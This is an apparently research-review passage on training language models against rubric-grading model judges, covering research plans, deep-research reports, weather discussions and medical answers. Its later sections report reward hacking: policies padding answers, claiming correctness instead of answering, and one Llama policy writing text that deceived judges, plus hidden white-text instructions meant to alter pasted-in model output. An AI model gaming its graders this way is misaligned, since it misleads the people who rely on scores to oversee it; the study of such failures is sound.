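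Removing either the guidelines or the goal-specific rubric from the judge's instructions lowered scores considerably, but the test graded plans on both, which favored the full method. To check for this, Goel and colleagues had model judges compare plans without using a rubric. The full method won 63.4% of comparisons with the guidelines-only version and 69.1% with the rubric-only version. On feasibility, however, it won only 16.2% of comparisons with the guidelines-only version. The rubric seems to have made the plans more complete but less practical.

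A hidden rubric helps a judge check what a plan contains more than whether the content is sound. A judge can easily find a stopping rule in a plan, but deciding whether the rule would work takes knowledge that the rubric may not supply. Consistent with this, three stronger judges who graded the same plans agreed more on whether a plan covered the criterion (kappa of about 0.6) than on overlooked flaws and the quality of the justification (about 0.35 or lower).

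### What machine-learning experts preferred

For the human study, Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, who compared the trained model's plans with the base model's. The 100 test goals came from papers that the two conferences had selected for special presentation. Three experts assessed each goal, taking 45 minutes apiece, for a total of 225 hours. The instructions referred to the plans only as A and B. After catching a pilot annotator using a language model, the researchers hid instructions in white text that would affect a model's output if anyone pasted the task into it.

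The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of individual assessments, plus or minus 5.3 points, not for 70% of research goals as the paper's abstract states. All three experts agreed on 33 goals, and they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 of them. Three independent raters who each chose the trained model 70% of the time would all choose it on about 34 goals in 100 (0.7³) and all reject it on about 3 (0.3³), so the 31 out of 33 adds little to the 70% result.

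The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. On this scale, a 6 means a plan is useful to an average graduate student but sometimes vague or mistaken, and an 8 means it is clear and has only minor mistakes. So the gain is modest, and the base model's plans were already usable. The experts also compared the plans on five questions.

| Which plan ... | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|
| better addresses the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
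| would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| proposes a sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36.4% |

The trained model lost on the last two. The experts commented that the base model's plans were simpler but were often vague or broke an explicit constraint, while the trained model's plans tested more of what the goal implied. The experts evidently cared more about completeness than simplicity. Someone who, unlike the experts, had to run the extra experiments might weigh the two differently. The 73.4% on outcomes is also a prediction, since nobody ran the experiments.

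The experts saw the rubrics only after comparing the plans. They rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan, so the criteria that models extracted from papers were mostly reasonable. They also found that the trained model's plans satisfied 79.8% of the items, up from 73.8% for the base model's. This increase matters because the experts, unlike the judge, had no part in the training.

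### The experts' gain and the model juries' gain

The experts' overall score and the share of items they judged satisfied both rose by about 8% in relative terms. The abstract reports larger relative gains of 12–22% from a jury of three models (GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet), although the results section gives 10–15%. The larger gains may not be due to inflated jury scores, since averaging the scores that Goel and colleagues list for each judge suggests another explanation.

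| Graders and field | Base model | Trained model | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, machine learning | 73.8% | 79.8% | 6.0 | 8.1% |
| Model jury, machine learning | 25.6% | 31.4% | 5.8 | 22.6% |
| Model jury, medicine | 39.6% | 45.0% | 5.4 | 13.6% |
| Model jury, preprints | 27.3% | 30.6% | 3.2 | 11.8% |

The jury's largest relative gain was in machine learning, the field that the experts also rated. The two groups found almost the same improvement there in percentage points. Their relative gains differ because the experts passed about three-quarters of the base model's items and the jury passed about a quarter. The experts usually accepted an item if the plan addressed it at all, while the model judges required the plan to address it without weaknesses. The experts' ratings show the larger relative change if one counts unsatisfied items instead, which fell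 by 23% for the experts and 8% for the jury.

The experts' and the jury's results are similar in points, which is encouraging. The comparison is rough, though, because the experts graded 100 goals while the jury graded all 685 in the test set, and the two groups often disagreed about individual items.

There are no expert ratings to compare with the jury's ratings for medicine and the preprints. The three judges also disagreed in these fields when they compared plans without the rubric. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro preferred the trained models' plans in 56% to 69% of comparisons. Claude-4-Sonnet preferred them in only 29.3% for the preprints and 28.5% for medicine, although it had scored the same models above the base model in both fields when it used the rubric.

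Claude-4-Sonnet matched the experts' majority preference in machine learning only 50% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5-Thinking, so its verdict doesn't show that medical researchers would prefer the base model. But it does show that a plan can satisfy more of a rubric and still lose when the same judge compares it directly with another plan. The gains outside machine learning are good evidence that the plans cover more of the rubric, but much weaker evidence that researchers would choose them.

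### Where the self-graded gains stopped transferring

The 30B judge kept giving the model higher scores as training went on. Goel and colleagues also had Claude-4-Sonnet grade plans from successive checkpoints, using the same rubrics. Both scores rose until about step 120, after which Claude's did not keep up with the 30B judge's. Gains in specific detail stopped showing up in Claude's scores after step 140. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect inflated the 30B judge's scores.

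They therefore chose the checkpoint from step 100 for the human study. They used a stronger judge to pick this stopping point, before the two scores diverged, so the 70% preference doesn't show how the experts would have rated a policy trained for twice as long.

On one guideline, efficiency in cost and effort, the training judge's grades rose during training while Claude's fell. The experts' low rating for feasibility supports Claude's grades, so at least part of the self-graded gain was false even at the chosen checkpoint. Using a second judge had exposed the problem before any expert read a plan. A company training its most capable model may have no stronger judge to use, and Goel and colleagues say that human experts would then have to do this checking.

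### Reports graded on changing or learned rubrics

To write a research report, a model also has to find and read sources. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained an open model for this task with rubrics that evolve during training. The model searches the web, opens pages and attaches each citation to the exact words that the source supports.

One reason to change a rubric during training is that items stop being useful in GRPO once every report in a group satisfies them. Such an item adds the same amount to each reward, so subtracting the group's mean cancels it out. The policy therefore learns less from a fixed rubric as it improves, and adding new items can again separate good reports from weaker ones.

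The 8-billion-parameter model from *DR Tulu* scored 43.4 on DeepResearch Bench, which has 50 research questions in Chinese and 50 in English. Language models grade the reports on comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability. The score therefore reflects the models' grades and doesn't establish whether people would prefer these reports to the base model's.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used human judgments at an earlier stage, to train a model that writes a grading rubric for each question. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with three experts judging each pair. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning. A rubric earned +1 if grading with it scored the experts' preferred report higher and −1 if it didn't.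 A language model also scored the rubric's quality, and badly formatted rubrics lost a point.

Scoring with the trained generator's rubrics identified the preferred report in 65.7% of new pairs. The experts agreed with one another on 71.4% of paired judgments, so there was limited room to do better. Lv and colleagues then trained the same research agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, with several kinds of rubric.

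| Rubric used for the reward | Picks the experts' preferred report | Trained agent on DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (agent before this training) | – | 41.8 |
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| Rubrics written by GPT-5 | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Generator trained by imitation | about 60% | 43.4 |
| Generator trained on preferences | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The rubrics that best matched human preferences produced the best agent, but larger gains in agreement did not always bring larger gains in the agent's score. Going from the general rubric to GPT-5's rubrics improved agreement with the experts by 12 points and the score by only 0.5. Going from GPT-5's rubrics to the best-matching ones improved agreement by about 5 points and the score by 5.9.

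Language-model judges gave all the scores in the last column. The experts rated the reports used as training data, not those that the trained agents wrote. The agent improved most in comprehensiveness and depth, by more than 9 points each, compared with 3.4 for instruction following. The rubric generator's reward also depended partly on a language model's grade of how comprehensively the rubric covered its question. A preference for broad coverage shared by these language models could therefore account for part of the improvement.

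The human data may also contain little information about factual accuracy. Lv and colleagues wanted pairs of similar quality, so they removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them. This makes the preferences more informative about fine differences in usefulness or completeness, but it left the generator few examples from which to learn that a false claim should outweigh good organization.

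### Weather reports checked claim by claim

*Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) used a reward that deals with facts more directly. It trained two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, to write forecast discussions for the continental United States. Each model runs Python code to examine weather data, then describes the coming days. The "forecast" data are records of the weather that later occurred, so the task tests interpretation and writing rather than prediction.

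For each date there is a discussion that the National Weather Service published at the time. Half of the reward's design is a rubric with six criteria, such as whether the report puts the main hazards first. The other half compares individual claims. A judge splits both reports into claims and labels each one as supported, refuted or not addressed by the other report. Yu and colleagues define

$$P = \frac{S}{S+F}, \qquad R = \frac{S^*}{N^*}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

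where $S$ and $F$ are the numbers of the model's claims that the official report supports and refutes, $S^*$ is the number of official claims that the model's report supports, and $N^*$ is the number of official claims. Before the judge's scores count at all, the server checks that the model has actually obtained the required data.

$P$ excludes claims that the official report doesn't address. In one report by the trained 27B model, the training judge, gpt-oss-120b, found that the official report supported four claims, refuted one and didn't address four. Precision was therefore 4/5, or 0.80, though the official report supported fewer than half of the claims. The unaddressed claims may well be true, but adding more of them doesn't lower the $F_1$ score, so only the rubric can discourage padding or invention.

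Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Google's Gemma-3-27B also graded the trained models, using the same rubric and instructions. On 197 test dates, the mean score across three judges and two measures rose from 0.347 to 0.438 for the 4B model and from 0.506 to 0.571 for the 27B model. Some of the gain came from a first stage of training on weather questions with checkable answers, but the means still reached 0.423 and 0.558 without it, so most of the gain came from training against the judge.

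Scores also improved under judges that weren't used in training. For the 4B model, $F_1$ rose by 67% under the training judge and by 24% and 60% under the other two. The 67% is inflated because the training judge was the strictest and gave the lowest starting score. The absolute gain under that judge, about 0.09, was the smallest of the three. These results are more convincing because Yu and colleagues reported the final checkpoint of each run instead of picking the best one.

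Unlike the gain over the untrained model, the claimed win over the strongest competitor depends on the training judge's scores. The trained 27B model averaged 0.571 across all six scores, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna at 0.556. Without the training judge's two scores, GPT-5.6-Luna is marginally ahead, averaging 0.718 to the trained model's 0.714.

In this study, people checked the judges but not the finished reports. Three meteorologists labeled 100 claims without knowing which report each came from. The training judge matched their majority label on 63 claims, and pairs of meteorologists matched each other on 46 to 57. This suggests the judge labels claims about as consistently as the experts do, but a forecaster reading a whole report may care much more about one mistake than about several correct claims.

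The 27B report with a precision of 0.80 described the Southeast as stable and largely dry, while the official report warned of severe weather there. All three judges marked that sentence as refuted, but the training judge counted it as one of nine claims and accepted a later sentence that repeated the error. Yu and colleagues call expert comparisons of complete reports an important next step.

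## The case that the gains come from the judge's errors

Reinforcement learning teaches a policy to do whatever raises its score, so if the judge overlooks a false sentence in a report, the policy can learn to write more like it. Skeptics therefore argue that much of the rise in scores comes from answers that the judge wrongly credits, and that this part grows as training continues.

### How a mistake becomes a habit

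Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias toward certain features and $\epsilon$ is random error. Random error favors different answers each time, so it mostly slows learning down. A bias favors the same feature in every group. If a judge overrates answers that end with good wishes, those answers will tend to score above their group's average, and GRPO will make such endings more common. Reward hacking, on this definition, means that the average of $B$ rises while real quality stays flat or falls.

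Nobody can measure $B$ separately in an ordinary judge, so Wang, Hao and colleagues added a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge and raised the reward by 0.5 whenever an answer had one chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. This let them track the score with and without the bonus. In six of eight runs, the total reward kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. A policy trained on HealthBench conversations with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for a policy trained without any bonus. The experiment shows that a bias can reverse a gain, but not how often this happens, since a real judge's biases are probably less crude than a fixed bonus of 0.5.

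In the other two runs, the policy never exploited the bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that it too rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) offers more direct evidence from mathematics problems with known answers. It used a judge built to accept any solution whose final result lacked the usual box. In training, one policy began exploiting this error at about step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such solutions. Another, without suitable preparation, wrote only 5 such solutions in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the error. The harm a judge's error does in training therefore depends on whether the policy comes across it, and the judge's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't show whether it will.

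### A policy that learned to deceive its judges

The most extreme case comes from the experiment by Liu and colleagues with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. The gold judge graded about 164,000 answers to general prompts on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its grades. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

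On ordinary answers, both kinds of judge agreed closely with the gold judge. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately reached 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 85.9. Despite these similar scores, the two kinds of judge led to opposite results in training.

The judges that scored immediately led to the usual over-optimization, and most of the policies trained against them ended with the highest possible reward. With larger training judges, the gold score peaked higher and declined later, but it still declined. It also declined when Liu and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, at all four strengths they tried.

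With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The researchers read 100 answers from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that, in all of them, it no longer did what users asked and instead wrote text that misled judges into giving high scores.

On Arena-Hard, the same answers also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. Liu and colleagues produced a second deceptive policy by training against a judge that compared answers in pairs.

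| Model | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Arena-Hard, difficult requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a judge that scores single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, without this training | 18.6% | 14.2% |

These scores already include the benchmark's correction for style. Without it, the second policy won 99.2% of creative-writing comparisons and 97.2% of the others. Arena-Hard also uses different prompts from the training data, so the result is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a separate benchmark to confirm a gain. But both misled judges come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have been misled too.

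Instructions didn't solve the problem either. The gold judge's prompt already said to treat answers crafted to win a high score as very poor. The researchers then revised the prompt to target the pattern they had found, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The reasoning judges' policies may have deceived the gold judge as well because those judges learned from its reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold judge's reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter version agreed with the gold judge almost as well, at 85.1, but policies trained against it lost the gold judge's approval, as policies usually do. Copying the reasoning may have given the other judges the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so that a policy that misled one of them would also mislead the gold judge.

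Liu and colleagues tested whether specific criteria prevent this. They had the gold judge write a rubric for each prompt and gave it to a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately. The rubrics raised that judge's agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 60.9 without fine-tuning and from 87.8 to 89.7 with it. Policies trained against the fine-tuned judge still hacked the reward much as they had without the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics help judges notice deliberately added faults, which is compatible with this result. A rubric can make a judge more accurate on the answers that models usually write, while training moves the policy toward unusual answers that the judge still scores wrongly.

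The deception succeeded to this degree only with Llama-3.1-8B. The two policies based on Qwen models did not reach similar scores on Arena-Hard. The deception also appeared late in long runs, whereas the models that people preferred in the POLARIS and research-plan studies had trained for 160 and 100 steps. This comparison is rough because the number of answers per step varies between studies. Human raters would have noticed immediately that such answers didn't do the task. The experiment therefore shows that a very high score from two judges can be worthless, but it doesn't explain the gains that human raters confirmed.

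### Counting the credits that a panel rejects

Most judging errors are less obvious. For example, a judge can credit well-written medical advice for something it lacks. Mahmoud and colleagues measured such errors by comparing judges on individual criteria.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field they ran the training twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which had supplied the reward in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the strong judge was gpt-oss-120b. Their panel of three models from different companies was the reference. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge matched it on 92.1% in both fields.

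Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues graded answers to 300 test prompts and looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects, weighted by the importance of each criterion:

$$E = \frac{\sum w\,N\,U}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. $U$ is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. An invented example with four criteria shows how the count works.

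| Weight | Training judge 25 steps ago | Training judge now | Panel members who accept | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | not met | met | 3 of 3 | New credit, accepted |
| 8 | not met | met | 0 of 3 | New credit, rejected |
| 6 | met | met | 0 of 3 | Ignored, because the credit is old |
| 2 | not met | met | 1 of 3 | New credit, not counted as rejected |

The new credits have a total weight of 10 + 8 + 2 = 20, and the unanimously rejected credit has a weight of 8, so the exploitation rate is 8/20, or 40%. Requiring all three rejections makes this estimate conservative, since the rate would be 50% if two were enough.

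| Training judge and field | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of what the policy was newly credited for. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the run with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejection rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

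The starting rates don't necessarily show that the policy had learned to exploit anything. Even before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria, and some of its ordinary mistakes will appear as new credits whenever the policy writes a different answer. The increase in those rates is stronger evidence of exploitation, although part of it could arise because easy improvements run out, leaving mistakes as a larger share of the new credits. But random mistakes would not raise the total reward over time. GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising after the panel's had leveled off, so the policy was accumulating mistakes in its favor.

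The exploitation rate covers only new credits, so it can be high even when the policy is much better than it was at the start. On the medical prompts, the panel's reward for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.246 to about 0.379, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, so the policy kept most of its gain by the panel's grading.

The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion grades per field, for answers by older GPT-4 models. They used macro-F1, which averages a grader's accuracy on passes and on failures. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, while GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. This supports ranking the panel above the weak judge, but only by a few points, and an expert might have accepted some of the credits the panel rejected.

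### The downturn on outside benchmarks

If the policy is learning GPT-4o-mini's errors, its advantage should shrink when a different judge grades it on different criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues ran such a test with HealthBench, evaluating both medical policies on the same 1,000 conversations throughout training.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
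| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and then declined, while its training reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy lost 25% of its gain, but their scores show a loss of about 19%. At step 450 it was still well ahead of the untrained model. The policy trained with the strong judge improved until about step 350 and then held nearly all of its gain.

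*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B, again using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, graded the same answers every 20 steps. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, both judges' scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points.

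The decline was much larger on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions with rubrics, where Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. This confirmation is only partly independent, because both studies come from Scale AI and take their training rubrics from the same collection, RubricHub, though they used different policies and reference judges.

Yang and colleagues also explain why the gap's widening matters more than its size. If GPT-4o-mini always gave 20 points too many, its curve would lie 20 points above an accurate judge's, but the two curves would rise and fall together. A constant bias in either judge can't make one score fall while the other rises, but a bias that grows as the answers change could. For example, if Claude marked answers down for some feature that became more common during training, its score would fall even if readers didn't mind that feature.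 Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves alone can't rule this out. They also examined the answers and the overcredited criteria, and both pointed to formulaic shortcuts in the policy's writing.

### Three kinds of mistaken credit

To find out what the judges were getting wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each unanimous rejection across the four main runs and had a smaller model sort the descriptions. The 53,447 cases fell into three groups of similar size. The earlier sore-throat rubric can illustrate each group.

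- In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave full credit for part of a requirement. An answer might say that most sore throats are viral but leave out that antibiotics don't act on viruses.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something as stated when the answer only implied it. An answer that antibiotics "won't help here" might receive credit for an explanation it never gave.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related point in place of the required one. General advice to rest might pass as a way to ease the pain.

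The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and changed little during training. The policy got more credit from mistakes the judge had been making all along. Unlike the Llama policy in the study by Liu and colleagues, it didn't move on to new kinds of exploitation.

These errors are also milder than deception. An answer that explains half of the point about viruses may still be better than one that doesn't mention viruses. But the panel grades each criterion yes or no, so it rejects a partly met criterion just as it rejects one that the answer ignores. An answer could therefore improve for a reader while adding to the exploitation rate.

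### A warning sign without a second judge

Checking each criterion with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubric. The policy first writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

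$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If it is −0.60 with the rubric and −0.85 without it, the gap is −0.25, so removing the rubric makes each token about 78% as probable on a geometric average ($e^{-0.25} \approx 0.78$). As the gap approaches zero, the policy becomes more likely to write the same thing without the rubric as it would with it.

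In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so under the weak judge it did not show that the policy had stopped improving. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training without running another judge.

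For this to work, the answers written with the rubric must remain good throughout training. The panel confirmed that they did under the weak judge, where the risk of decline was greatest. In medicine, their scores ranged from 0.75, for the untrained model, to 0.83. Without the rubric, the untrained model scored 0.246 and the best checkpoint of that run scored about 0.379. The untrained model could already satisfy most criteria when told what they were, so much of what the model has to learn is how to anticipate them.

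The gap measures how closely the policy's ordinary writing resembles its writing with the rubric. It would also approach zero if the policy learned to follow a bad rubric, so it can't be used to detect every problem with the reward.

### Credit for claiming to be correct

Some judging errors become visible when the same judge grades the same answers again under stricter instructions. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used this check while comparing two ways to prepare a model for training against a judge. In both, the model learns from a larger model that has seen the rubric. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates the larger model's complete answers, while in on-policy distillation, it writes its own answers and learns to match the larger model's next-token probabilities. The two resulting models then trained on RubricHub science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

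After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the judge gave the first policy an average score of 0.830 and the second 0.894. But many of the first policy's answers contained a claim to be complete and correct instead of the derivation or explanation requested. A search for phrases typical of such claims flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers and 1.7% of the second's.

The researchers had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers with new instructions to give no credit for such claims and to quote the text that satisfied each content criterion. They removed credit when the quotation was missing or did not contain the required content.

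| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Flagged answers | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The first policy lost more than half of its score, and nearly all of the loss came from the judge's new verdicts rather than the check on quotations. Under the original grading, all eight answers to a prompt had received full credit in 41.2% of groups. The rewards within those groups no longer differed, so the judge could not guide the policy on those prompts.

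The preparation may explain the difference. The larger model was told to maximize its rubric score when it wrote the answers that the student imitated, and some of those answers may have included claims of compliance alongside real content. The student would then have started reinforcement learning already in the habit of making such claims, which the judge happened to reward. This fits the finding in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that policies exploit errors they already come across.

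The problem persisted in a separate run without the instruction to maximize the score. The policy increasingly wrote outlines of what an answer should contain instead of the answer. By step 896, a rule for detecting such outlines flagged 42.6% of its answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule also flags some legitimate step-by-step advice, so not every flagged answer was an attempt to gain false credit.

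The researchers regraded only answers that matched patterns they already knew, so they could have missed other shortcuts, including in the policy that looked clean. The stricter instructions may also have removed some credit that an answer deserved. Still, Qwen3-32B detected the empty claims once instructed to look for them, whereas gpt-oss-120b missed the deceptive answers in Liu and colleagues' study even with such instructions. Some judging errors are therefore easy to correct, but only after someone has read the answers and found the pattern.

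### Gains that judging errors do not explain

If judging errors produced most of the gain, the training judge's score should diverge from a better judge's score as training continues. The scores did diverge when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the training reward and the panel's reward both rose and stayed close together. The HealthBench score, which uses other criteria and another grader, rose too. gpt-oss-120b still made mistakes, but the policy did not increasingly exploit them as training continued.

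The Llama policy got undeserved high scores from this same model, so using it as the judge doesn't guarantee an accurate reward. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model check separate criteria and stopped after about 475 steps, while Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps against smaller models trained to reproduce its overall scores. Neither experiment shows which of these differences mattered, or whether the gains that appeared real in the shorter run would have held up if it had lasted twice as long.

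Gains can also remain when the grader is told to discount shortcuts. Wang, Shi and colleagues graded their main results with GPT-4o-mini and instructed it to ignore empty claims of compliance. On three benchmarks, models scored higher after reinforcement learning, however they had been prepared. For a 7-billion-parameter model prepared by distillation, the score on research questions rose from 0.614 to 0.797. GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge, as the exploitation rates show, but it didn't supply the reward in this study.

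Human ratings are harder for skeptics to dismiss, because the judge's errors cannot account for improvements that people found without seeing its scores. People approved almost as many of the trained model's Chinese greetings as the judge did, and machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's research plans.

The skeptical explanation works best for the later part of long runs with weak judges, when the reward keeps rising while other measures fall. It works less well for the early part of the same runs, when training against even GPT-4o-mini produced gains that better judges also credited. It also doesn't explain why, in the strong-judge runs, model judges that compared answers without a rubric mostly preferred the base model's answers, even though the panel agreed that the trained policy met more of the criteria.

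## The case that answers improve on what the rubric lists and worsen elsewhere

A judge can grade every criterion correctly and still give the higher score to the worse answer, because a rubric lists only some of the things that make an answer good. Some researchers therefore think training improves answers on the points in the rubric but makes them worse in ways the rubric barely penalizes, such as padding and false claims. Their main evidence concerns medical advice, and nearly all of it comes from model judges rather than people.

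### The same answers, with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical policy they trained with gpt-oss-120b, the more accurate of their two training judges. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared the policy's last checkpoint with the base model on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't.

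Excluding prompts on which either comparison ended in a tie leaves 432, and on these the shares were 86.3% and 82.2%. On 304 of the 432, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

In the rubric-free comparison, each judge read every pair in both orders and rated both answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
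| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. Correctness fell by 0.85 on a scale where a 5 means one or two incorrect claims and a 3 means three or four, which is roughly one more false claim per answer. Each of the three judges preferred the base model on 68% to 73% of prompts, so the result does not depend on any single judge.

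However, the rubric-free judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. The second instruction closely describes the trained model's faults, so it may have widened the base model's lead. Judges whose prompt emphasized thoroughness might have preferred the trained model more often.

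Judging errors account for part of the loss. GPT-5.4 rated the medical policy 2.26 points lower overall after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and 0.95 points lower after training with gpt-oss-120b. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points. The loss was less than half as large with the better judge in both fields, though each figure comes from a single training run. Even with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the science policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its base model.

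### What most of the weight rewards

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the remaining loss comes from what the rubrics contain. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and criteria in neither group carried the rest.

| What the criteria reward | Share of weight | Met by base model | Met by trained model |
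|---|---|---|---|
| Including particular topics, lists or facts | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Including safety advice, such as seeing a doctor | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and presentation | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Making no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaving out specified faults | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

A typical criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The model can meet it by adding a sentence, and its score does not drop if that sentence makes the answer harder to use.

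The rubric's weights give the model little incentive to avoid errors or unwanted content. The trained model met 14.9 percentage points more of the criteria that reward including something, which added about 13.4 points to its total score (0.902 × 14.9). Failing every criterion that penalizes errors or unwanted content would have lowered its score by only 4.4 points (0.086 × 51.6), about a third of that gain. A criterion that forbids false statements is also graded yes or no, so after one false claim, further false claims don't lower the score on that criterion.

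The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through eight checkpoints, so that differences in prompt difficulty wouldn't distort the comparison. As answers met more of the criteria that reward including something, they made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01), so the answers seem to contain more errors because they make more claims.

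Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. Any two quantities that rise throughout a training run will correlate, so the figures can't show that the balance of the rubric caused the errors. Training again with different rubric weights or added penalties, as they suggest, would test the cause directly.

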